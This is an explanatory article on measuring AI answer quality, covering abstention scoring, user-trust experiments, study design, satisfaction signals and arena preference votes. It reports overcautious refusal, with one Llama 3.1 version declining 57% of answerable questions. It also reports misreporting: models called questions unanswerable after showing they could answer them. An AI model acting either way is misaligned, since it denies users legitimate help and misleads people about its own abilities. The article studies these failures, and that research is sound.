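| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers | Plain accuracy | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90 | 60 |
| Declines when unsure | 80 | 2 | 18 | 98% | 80 | 74 |

Suppose one system answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 90 right, while a more cautious system gets 80 right and 2 wrong and declines to answer the other 18. The system that always answers has the higher plain accuracy. But if each correct answer earns 1 point, each error loses 3 points and declining scores 0, the cautious system scores higher, with 74 points (80 − 6) against 60 (90 − 30).

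With this penalty, a system should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. If c is the probability that its answer is right, the expected score for answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × 3 = 4c − 3,

which is positive only when c is above 0.75. Suppose both rows describe the same system with different settings. By declining 18 questions, it gave up 10 right answers and avoided 8 wrong ones. Its answers to those questions would have been right only 56% of the time, so it did well to decline them.

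For a system to gain by answering only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for an error must be t / (1 − t). This is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (OpenAI's paper on hallucination gives this formula but lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, which must be a slip.) In the example, the cautious system scores higher when the penalty is above 1.25 points. Choosing a penalty therefore means judging how harmful an error is, and a penalty suitable for a quiz would be too low for drug doses.

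OpenAI recommends stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. Otherwise, whether a system that answers readily outscores one that often declines depends on the penalty for errors. Stating the threshold lets the same system adjust its behaviour, and evaluators can check whether it makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

Developers can also penalize errors in training. In one example from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model got a logic puzzle wrong 62.5% of the time when trained without a penalty and 4.7% of the time when trained with a penalty of 1. But the models' stated reasons for declining looked much the same whether they had avoided an error or given up on a question that less cautious versions often got right, so users could not use those reasons to tell whether a refusal was justified.

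### Why refusal rates vary

The share of questions that a system declines can depend heavily on how the evaluator asks. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which models chose the option "Unknown" for some questions. When the researchers removed that option and asked again, the models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the option available, the models had therefore declined some questions that they could have answered correctly.

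Those refusals were not necessarily all mistakes, because with 3 points off per error, a system that is 66% sure should decline. The models' explanations were a clearer problem. When the researchers asked the models why they had declined, the models said in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was unanswerable, although they had just shown that they could often answer.

What the user and the assistant have said in a conversation also affects how often a model declines to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a user's insistence on a claim raised gpt-oss's refusal rate by 41.3 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. Insistence made almost no difference to Gemma, but a confident earlier message from the assistant lowered its refusal rate by 31.9 points. Some of the increase for gpt-oss may have come from the request itself, because the user asked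 the model to confirm the claim and the researchers counted failure to confirm it as a refusal.

Too much caution can make a system nearly useless. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but declined to answer 57% of those it should have answered.

### How users rate refusals

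Nahar and colleagues also tested how people react to refusals. Their 599 participants each went through 18 questions and answers on everyday subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct answers, plausible false ones and refusals. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw few or many, with or without an explanation. The explanation was either that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

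People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones, though they did not necessarily recognise them as false.

Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Even when refusals were rare and explained, average satisfaction was slightly lower than in the group that saw none. Nahar and colleagues also found that people rated the answers from a system that sometimes declined as no more accurate than those from a system that never did. People with a strong desire for definite answers gave lower ratings to systems that declined, and were worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

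Given these results, maximising satisfaction conflicts with penalising errors. The cautious system in the worked example replaced 10 right answers and 8 wrong ones with refusals. If people like both right and wrong answers better than refusals, each of those 18 changes lowers average satisfaction. A developer who compared the two systems by satisfaction would choose the one with five times as many errors. Training can build in the same preference, because human raters often favour confident answers over hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

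The experiment may exaggerate how much people dislike refusals in ordinary use. All its questions had known answers, so a refusal could easily look like incompetence. Participants had not asked the questions themselves and did not have to act on the answers. Someone who followed false advice about a contract and lost money might well wish the system had declined. Ratings collected straight after an answer miss this regret, but researchers could capture some of it by telling participants which answers were false and asking them to rate the system again.

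## Designing a user study whose results hold

Studies of explanations, sources and expressed uncertainty may disagree partly because researchers set them up differently. Before collecting data, a researcher has to choose the questions, the share of wrong answers, the participants and their pay, what each person sees, and the analysis.

### Questions that participants cannot answer alone

Participants who already know an answer can ignore whatever the system shows with it. Palod and colleagues used exam problems too hard for their participants to check. They also asked participants before each problem whether they knew the answer, to analyse those cases separately.

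A pilot test shows whether the questions are hard enough. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tried 30 two-option questions on 90 students, who got 47% right on average. Scores on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. On a question near 50%, most people are probably guessing, whereas at 19% most people hold a false belief. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people got wrong, which favours popular misconceptions. A researcher interested in people who don't know the answer should choose questions near 50%.

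People are also easier to sway when they are unsure. For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose questions on which each participant had low confidence, 21% on average. An AI assistant then talked participants out of their answers 79% of the time. They describe the persuasion rates as the high end of what can be expected, not a typical result.

### How many wrong answers to plant

Researchers often make half of the system's responses wrong because they can observe overreliance only when a response is wrong. Kim and colleagues collected 2,464 final answers from participants, who had seen a wrong response in 1,232 of those cases. If people accept about 70% of wrong responses, the standard error of that rate is 1.3 percentage points. If only 10% of responses were wrong, it would be 2.9 points, and the study would need five times as many participants to be equally precise.

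The drawback of testing a system that is wrong half the time is that few people would keep using one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that automated aids may be worse than no aid when their reliability falls below about 70–75%. People using a more accurate system see fewer errors and may check its answers less, so an experiment with a half-wrong system could underestimate how readily they accept the remaining errors.

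Jones and colleagues tested whether people's experience with an AI assistant changes how much they rely on it. Each of 123 students discussed five questions with the assistant and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Its answer was adopted by 95% of students if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. When the fifth answer was wrong, 96% of students in the always-right group and 71% in the half-right group adopted it, but these figures come from only 24 and 21 students, respectively.

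These differences depended on feedback. Jones and colleagues report that, across four experiments, people who received feedback followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The planted error rate therefore probably had little influence on Kim and colleagues' participants, who never found out which answers were wrong.

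Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on an AI tool by how much people bid to use it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, rather than their bid, to use the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to you. Someone who values it at 30 cents but bids 20 would miss out if the price were 25, and if they bid 40, they might have to pay 35.

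Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had worked for participants as often as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids were lower when the error rate was higher, but the differences were much smaller than the error rates justified. Participants may also have doubted their ability to write good prompts.

A better system can also reduce people's effort. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. Those given high-quality AI recommendations spent less time and were less accurate than those given lower-quality ones. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

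Rare errors may also be harder to notice, even when people are looking for them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one, and a smaller share when such cells were more common. A user checking a mostly accurate chatbot is also looking for something rare, though inspecting cells is only loosely similar to judging answers.

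Acceptance rates from an experiment in which half the answers are wrong may not apply to a more accurate system. Researchers can test whether the rates change by giving separate groups different error rates, or by letting participants use an accurate system, with feedback, before planting errors.

When a task is quick, a study can keep the AI's error rate realistic and still show each participant several errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same face and kept the AI about 93% accurate. In the first experiment, each person made 144 judgments with AI help and saw 10 or 11 wrong predictions, which participants often failed to reject. A study can't include nearly as many trials when each question takes a minute to read and answer.

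### Who takes part and what they earn

Participants' skill affects which mistakes they make. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, one strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Overall, when teams started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

Students or paid volunteers may be good enough for comparing two displays, but a researcher who wants to estimate how often nurses accept wrong answers about drug doses needs to recruit nurses.

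Palod and colleagues paid a bonus for correct judgments because participants with nothing to gain might accept or reject everything without reading it. A bonus suits studies of questions on which real users have something at stake. If real users would ask only out of curiosity, a bonus may make participants check more carefully than those users would. It also gives participants a reason to break the rules by looking up answers.

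### One display or several, prepared answers or live ones

Kim and colleagues showed every participant all eight kinds of response, which let the researchers compare each person's behaviour across them. But seeing one kind of response can change how people react to another. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against the system's answer when it came without an explanation, and one said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". A bare answer may seem more complete to someone who has seen no other kind.

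Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person one display, although this makes chance differences between groups larger. One display per person is also better when the study measures trust in the whole system, because a rating given after eight displays can't be attributed to any one of them.

Researchers who prepare the answers in advance can decide which are wrong and show everyone the same text. Ding and colleagues instead let participants ask a live chatbot their own questions. This is closer to ordinary use, but different groups asked different questions, and the analysis did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

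Jones and colleagues combined the two approaches by telling a live model, GPT-4.5, which answer to argue for. These conversations were much more persuasive than a one-line statement of the assistant's answer, so experiments with prepared text may underestimate how far people follow a chatbot. But a model told to persuade is not a typical chatbot. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, although the researchers published the transcripts.

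### An analysis plan fixed in advance

A researcher who tries several outcomes, exclusions and tests can usually find a significant result. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before analysing the data, lets readers see whether this happened. Anthis and colleagues preregistered the prediction that failures on easy tasks would discourage people more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference, and readers could have noticed if the paper had left the prediction out.

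The plan should also justify the sample size and list the grounds for excluding participants. Kim and colleagues used pilot data to calculate that they needed at least 300 people, then excluded 12 of 320 under three rules they had set in advance. Running many tests can still produce false positives, even if the tests are preregistered. Jones and colleagues planned 22 tests for their first experiment, enough that one or more could be significant by chance.

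### Repeated ratings from the same person

Ding and colleagues had 303 participants rate ten answers each. They compared the groups with zero, one and five citations by analysis of variance and reported F(2, 3037) = 10.23. F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. The second number in brackets is the number of observations minus the number of groups, so they counted 3,040 separate observations, whereas counting each person once would have given about 300.

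Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, since some people rarely give less than 8 and others rarely give more than 6. If each person gives m ratings, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be for independent ratings by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

When each person gives ten ratings and the correlation between those ratings is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 3,040 ratings carry about as much information as 820 independent ones. A rough correction is to divide F by the design effect and count people instead of ratings.

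| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings | Corrected F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,040 | 10.23 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,600 | 5.38 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 820 | 2.76 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 550 | 1.86 | 0.16 |

The difference between the groups is significant only if the correlation is below about 0.26. The paper's main text reports neither the correlation nor any correction for repeated ratings, but the ratings are public, so anyone can calculate the correlation. The conclusion that citations raise trust may still be right, since Li and Aral found a small effect in the same direction with many more participants.

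Recruiting more people is better than asking each person more questions, which helps little. If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them provide as much information as 2.7 independent ratings, and a hundred provide only as much as 3.3.

When each person rates every display, the correlation between that person's ratings makes the comparison more precise. A generous rater gives high marks to all the displays, so the generosity cancels out when they are compared. An analysis that ignores the correlation makes the result look less certain than it is.

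### A regression with terms for people and questions

A mixed-effects regression can handle either design. "Mixed" means that it combines effects of the displays, which the researcher wants to estimate, with random differences between people and questions. Written out in full, Kim and colleagues' model of agreement with the system is

log-odds of agreement = b0 + b1·W + b2·S + b3·E + b4·W·S + b5·W·E + b6·S·E + b7·W·S·E + u(person) + v(question).

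W is 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. S is 1 if the response has sources, and E is 1 if it has an explanation. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Modeling the log-odds keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

- b0 sets the level of agreement with a right answer that has no sources or explanation.
- b1 is the change when that bare answer is wrong.
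- b2 and b3 are the effects of adding sources or an explanation to a right answer. The estimate of b3 was 0.60, so an explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8.
- b4 and b5 are the differences in those effects when the answer is wrong. The estimate of b4 was −0.83, which means that the effect of sources on the odds was 0.44 times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. This term tests whether sources help people tell the two apart.
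- b6 allows sources and explanations together to do more or less than their separate effects would suggest, and b7 allows this to differ between right and wrong answers.
- u(person) is each participant's general tendency to agree. The model assumes that these values follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its width.
- v(question) does the same for questions, some of which attract more agreement than others whatever the display.

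For Ding and colleagues' ratings, a simpler version would be

rating = b0 + b1·(one citation) + b2·(five citations) + u(person) + error.

The correlation ρ is then the variance of u(person) divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For example, if ratings had a variance of 6, of which 1.8 came from differences between people, ρ would be 1.8/6, or 0.3.

Kim and colleagues' model accounts for differences in how readily people agree, but not in how much sources affect them. People who open links probably benefit more from sources. A researcher can add a term for such differences, called a random slope, if there are enough data to estimate it. Even simpler terms can fail in small samples. Jones and colleagues had to drop the question term from two tests with only 40 and 24 answers.

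### Trust after days or weeks

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, and a single rating at the end can miss changes in trust during the session. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 15 people about their trust at intervals while they used a program that labelled interview transcripts. Trust rose and then returned to its starting level among people who saw explanations, but fell among those who did not. From the final ratings alone, explanations would have appeared to make no difference. The sample is tiny, and the paper illustrates these patterns with only two people per group.

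In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) also found that trust changed over 20 legal cases. Participants estimated the prison sentence in each case before and after seeing an AI's advice. Their trust increased when the AI was accurate, and their reliance did not decline in either accuracy group.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered trial at Google DeepMind, provides the strongest evidence over several days. In the trial, 992 people each talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had information from a survey, and some had neither. Perceptions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated exposure, not with personalisation. Without the group whose chatbots had neither, the researchers could have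 mistaken the effect of repeated exposure for an effect of memory.

The trial excluded people who missed a session, and its 4,960 conversations amount to exactly five per person. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, which would make later ratings look better. Relationship advice also rarely has a correct answer.

Five days may be too short. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier work recommending at least four weeks to detect nonlinear changes. Novelty can also wear off. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a study in which people's attraction to a chatbot fell over seven short conversations in three weeks. None of these longer studies tracked how often people accepted right and wrong answers to factual questions, so claims about reliance after months of use still depend largely on short experiments.

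### Participants who use AI to answer

Online participants can paste a question into another chatbot. In a study of trust in AI, this biases measured overreliance downward, because a participant with a better chatbot will reject the planted errors. If 10% of participants did this and rejected every wrong answer, while the rest accepted 70% of them, measured overreliance would be 63%. Random assignment would spread these participants across the displays being compared, so differences between displays would usually shrink but not disappear.

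Estimates of how many survey participants use AI to help write their answers vary with the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 people and found that the share giving AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes and including questions designed to catch AI.

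Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, also found that researchers routinely approve AI-assisted submissions. Requiring participants to have a high approval rate, such as the 95% that Kim and colleagues required, may therefore fail to exclude people who submit them. The study included a survey of 2,500 Prolific users. Most reported only how many statements on a list applied to them, so they did not have to admit to using AI. The researchers could estimate AI use by comparing responses to lists with and without the statement about it.

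### Language models as simulated participants

Some researchers replace human participants with language models. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reviews studies in which models reproduced average human responses in economic games, moral judgments and politics. The models were worse at reproducing particular individuals and the variety among people, and they often answered more accurately than people would. This is a serious problem in studies of question-answering systems, where the researcher may choose questions that people can't answer and the simulated participant may already know the answers.

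*HumanLM* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model trained to simulate users. People wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with simulated ones, and 68.6% called the trained model's replies most similar or nearly identical to their own. But the 111 participants in the whole comparison came from Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin found the heaviest use of AI. If any of them used a chatbot to write their replies, the match would have looked better than it was.

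A proper test of whether models can simulate study participants reruns human experiments with models in each condition and compares the results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) does this for ten models and 12 studies of individual judgment, strategic games and social behaviour. A good match in those studies would not show that models react to citations or refusals as people do.

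Simulated participants are more useful for finding faults in a study before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulations to improve a study's design and leaves the measurement to people. It also describes earlier work in which different models gave significantly different response patterns to the same specification, so even a trial run should use more than one model.

### A checklist for reading a study

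| What to look for | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | Far above guessing, people did not need the system; far below, the questions favour misconceptions |
| Share of wrong answers, and any feedback | The paper applies results from a half-wrong system to an accurate one |
| Separate results for right and wrong answers | The paper reports only average trust or agreement |
| Participants and pay | They know much more or less than intended users, or had nothing to gain from being right |
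| Number of displays per person | With several, people may have reacted to the contrast; with one, small groups may differ by chance |
| Source of the answers | Prepared text leaves out conversation; live answers may differ between groups |
| Degrees of freedom | They far exceed the number of people in a comparison between groups, and the analysis has no term for the person |
| Number of questions | The paper generalises from a handful, or has no term for the question |
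| Preregistered plan | The main result is not in it, or is one of many tests |
| Duration and dropouts | One session supports a claim about long-term trust, or only satisfied users stayed |
| Checks for AI use | The paper relies on approval ratings or a request not to use AI |
| Human or simulated participants | Nobody compared the simulation with people on the same task |

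## Measuring satisfaction in systems already in use

Once a system is public, its developer can observe far more people than any study could recruit, and those people are asking questions they care about. But the developer seldom knows which answers were right or what users thought of them, and has to infer satisfaction from how users behave.

### What each signal confuses

| Signal | Usual interpretation | What else it could mean |
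|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the answer | People who press the buttons may differ from those who don't |
| Follow-up question | The answer interested the user | The answer left something out |
| Rephrased question | The answer missed the point | The first question was unclear |
| Leaving without a click | The answer was no use | The answer was all the user needed |
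| Long sessions | The user was absorbed | The user was confused |
| Return visits | The user was satisfied | The user had no alternative, or came back out of habit |

Few users press a thumb, and those who do are not a random sample. If a share p of users are satisfied, a share a of those press thumbs-up, and a share b of the dissatisfied press thumbs-down, then

thumbs up / thumbs down = p / (1 − p) × a / b.

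The share of positive thumbs is a poor estimate of satisfaction because it also depends on how often satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 1% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, 89% of the thumbs are positive. If the rates are 1% and 4%, only 50% are. The share is more useful for comparing two versions of a system, as long as the ratio between the two rates is the same for both. A version that asks annoyed users for feedback would change that ratio.

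Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with what people wrote during a week of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Users gave more of their praise through ratings and more of their complaints in writing, so a developer who counted only ratings would overestimate user satisfaction. The comparison is rough because the programs that searched the text looked for only one kind of praise (thanks) and one kind of complaint.

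The same researchers treat a follow-up question as a possible sign of satisfaction and repeated rephrasing as a sign of dissatisfaction. But users may also ask a follow-up question because the answer was too short, as in the 2003 experiment with encyclopaedia answers.

Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* describes a study that labelled interactions as good, bad or unknown from the user's next message. By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as frequent as bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was highest for self-expression, at 7 to 1, and lowest for multimedia and technical help. Technical help may score badly partly because users soon find out when it doesn't work, whereas they may never notice a wrong date in a history answer. The method also can't rate the last answer in a conversation,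 because no message follows it. According to a passage quoted in National Review, messages the study classed as "Asking" did better both on this measure and in direct feedback from users, which counts in the method's favour.

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a long session can reflect either immersion or confusion, and that return visits come too late to guide frequent product changes.

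### A question-answering system in a company's search portal

Search engines have long used clicks to evaluate their results. Clicks are harder to interpret when the results page displays an answer, because a satisfied user may have no reason to click a result. Search researchers call leaving satisfied without clicking "good abandonment".

In *Beyond Accurate Answers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), all at Amazon, studied user satisfaction with a large technology company's internal search portal. They had added an extractive question-answering system, which displayed an answer above the ordinary results when its confidence was high enough. From July to September 2021, they collected 5.7 million queries, most of them three words or fewer. The system answered about 380,000, and users clicked through to the source of 22.3% of those answers. The researchers then read 600 query-answer pairs,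 including 200 random ones with a click and 200 without, and interviewed five employees. They sorted the answers into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Perfect | What "TIL" stands for: "Today I Learned" |
| To be verified | Whether dogs may enter an office: "no dogs are permitted", from a five-year-old newsletter |
| Situational | A team's office hours: a date that may have passed |
| Incomplete | "python web scraping": links about one framework |
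| Definition only | "self review": what one is, when the user may want to know how to write one |
| Relevant document | An error message: unhelpful text from a useful page |
| Plausible | Subscribing to a list with a team's address: instructions that look right but aren't |
| Irrelevant | Creating a file on a server: text about a configuration file |

Besides accuracy, users cared about who had written the source and how old it was. An answer about dogs could have scored 100% on exact match, but users did not trust it because it came from a five-year-old newsletter. They also valued imperfect answers that led them to a useful page. One interviewee said the answer ">95%" to a query about a model's accuracy stood out because it was a "straight number". Only 48% of the answers came from documents among the top ten search results, so the system often showed people something they might otherwise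 have missed.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the six types of answer between "perfect" and "irrelevant" improve the search experience. This is doubtful for answers that are plausible but wrong, because they satisfy users only until users act on them.

The researchers found good abandonment in only 3% of their sample. Irrelevant answers made up 49.5% of the answers without a click and 36.5% of those with one. If the samples represent the logs, users clicked on about 17% of the irrelevant answers and 27% of the others. Click-through can therefore help compare two versions of this system over thousands of queries, but it is weak evidence about any single answer. Some users may also have clicked because they doubted an answer and wanted to check it.

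Good abandonment was rare here mainly because perfect answers were rare. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs gives people much less reason to click. Most participants in the experiment with Theta never opened a link, even when the answer was wrong. The finding that clicks indicate quality probably does not extend to such systems.

### Satisfaction estimated by a language model

A language model can read every conversation, including those the user didn't rate, and estimate how satisfied the user was. Lin, Neville and colleagues developed a method called SPUR, in which the model first learns what to look for from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

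1. GPT-4 reads each rated conversation and lists up to three signs that the user was satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. It condenses these lists, one batch at a time, into ten criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude and follow-up questions, and ten for dissatisfaction, such as repetition and errors.
3. For each new conversation, it gives a criterion 0 if the pattern is absent and otherwise 1 to 10, depending on how much the pattern probably affected the user. The final score is the sum for satisfaction minus the sum for dissatisfaction.

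If a user thanks the system (+7), asks a follow-up question (+5) and has to repeat an earlier request (−4), the score is 8.

After learning from about 400 rated Copilot conversations, SPUR predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 of 75.4, averaged over satisfied and dissatisfied users in proportion to their numbers. GPT-4 without the learned criteria scored 68.3. A simple regression on a numerical summary of the text scored 73.3, so SPUR's main advantage over it is that developers can see the reasons for a score. The criteria need to suit the system. On three sets of conversations with task-oriented assistants, replacing the Copilot criteria with newly learned ones raised F1 by an average of 13%. For an assistant that made bookings, the new criteria included failed bookings and false confirmations.

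SPUR learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is biased towards the kind of person who gives them. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that also classifies conversations by criteria in plain language. According to *CAUSE*, the standard test sets for task-oriented assistants consist mostly of conversations with satisfied users, so they barely test whether a method can detect dissatisfaction.

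*BoRP*, from Alibaba's Qwen unit, scores conversations without asking the model to write a judgment. The method adds a favourable and an unfavourable statement to the same conversation, measures how the model's internal state differs between them, and converts the difference into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted the conversion to 700 sessions that experts had scored. Agreement with the experts was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. A larger model that wrote out its ratings reached 0.73. A smaller version of BoRP matched that larger model at about $4 per 100,000 sessions, which makes it practical to score all of a product's traffic.

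However, the experts scored other people's conversations, using a rubric that a language model had drafted. Such scores may be easier for a model to match than the users' own feelings.

Agreement is much lower when researchers ask the users themselves. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared model estimates with the ratings that 90 people in China gave to 6,474 individual answers while planning trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. Estimates from general-purpose judging methods correlated only weakly with the users' ratings (0.13 to 0.21). When the model also received a summary of how the same user had rated earlier answers, the correlation rose to 0.36, which still leaves about 87% of the variation unexplained.

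Much of that improvement probably came from knowing how generously each person rated. Simply reusing a rating the same user had given in a similar earlier exchange reached 0.33. A SPUR-style method was among the weakest, at 0.13, but the main comparison used a small model, Qwen3-8B. SPUR's developers chose GPT-4 because smaller models could not score the criteria accurately, so this is not a fair test of SPUR. In a smaller test with 20 users, a stronger model with access to the users' earlier ratings reached 0.42.

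*GAUGE* (2026) reports far higher agreement between models and people. Three annotators read 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks for simulated users, and two model judges had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with their satisfaction ratings. The annotators agreed with one another about as well. But they were rating conversations they had not taken part in, so personal expectations, which mattered so much to the users in China, had little influence. Their ratings of satisfaction, clarity and helpfulness were also almost unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. The judges' scores approximated human approval and, like it, failed to identify unsuccessful work.

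Weak agreement on single answers matters less when a developer compares averages over many users, because differences in how generously users rate largely cancel out. But averaging does not remove a judge's systematic preferences. A judge that rates long answers higher than users do will favour the wordier version of a system, however many conversations it scores.

### Preference votes and the Bradley-Terry model

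Users can choose between two answers instead of rating one. On public "arena" sites, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. This avoids the problem of some people rating more generously than others, because someone who finds everything mediocre still has to choose. But a vote doesn't show whether the winning answer met the user's need.

The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into a ranking by giving each system a strength, β, such that

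log-odds that A beats B = βA − βB.

If system A's strength is 0.4 higher than system B's, A should win 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%, of the votes between them. The computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two systems that voters never compared directly.

A system may win votes because its answers are longer or better formatted. To separate these effects, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of the answers:

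log-odds that A beats B = βA − βB + γ × z.

Here z is the difference between the two answers on some feature, such as length, and γ is how strongly that feature goes with winning. Length differences are measured relative to the combined length, because 20 extra words double a 20-word answer but add only 4% to a 500-word one. Length mattered more than headings, lists or bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the features.

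The adjustment treats length as only a matter of style. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers may also be better. If so, the model attributes to length some votes that people cast because of the content.

### What wins votes in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to answers that cite web pages. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 people from 136 countries used the site and cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of the questions were requests for a simple fact. The rest were requests for things like analysis, recommendations and explanations.

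The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length. The paper calls the features "normalized differences" without giving a formula. If this means that z is measured in standard deviations, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an equally strong rival would win

1 / (1 + e^−0.209) = 55%

of the votes. One standard deviation more length would give it 58%. If z is instead the difference divided by the total, as in the earlier work on length, an answer with twice as many citations would win only about 52%. Either way, the effect is modest in any one contest but could change the order of closely matched systems. For simple factual questions, the length coefficient was less than half as large, at 0.156.

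The researchers also used a language model to check whether the citations supported the claims next to them. It compared claims with cited pages in about 800 conversations and labelled each pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which suggests that voters rewarded both equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

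This fits Li and Aral's finding that people rarely notice one bad link, but votes are weaker evidence than an experiment. An answer that makes more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, and people may have voted for its content rather than its citations. Errors by the judging model would also make the two coefficients look more alike, because some citations labelled "irrelevant" would actually be supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

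Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited the sports pages of a news outlet.

### Whether researchers vote differently

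*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models in a contest received the same retrieved passages and had to answer in plain text. In a check of 400 contests, a second expert agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. In a similar check of 100 Search Arena contests, experts agreed with users 68% of the time.

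In the researchers' votes, the number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had a coefficient of −0.154. Unlike the public, the researchers seemed to penalise citations that did not support the claim.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that more citations made an answer slightly less likely to win. They also analysed 169 votes from ResearchQA, a set of questions judged by people with expertise at PhD level. Besides the number of citations, they measured their diversity:

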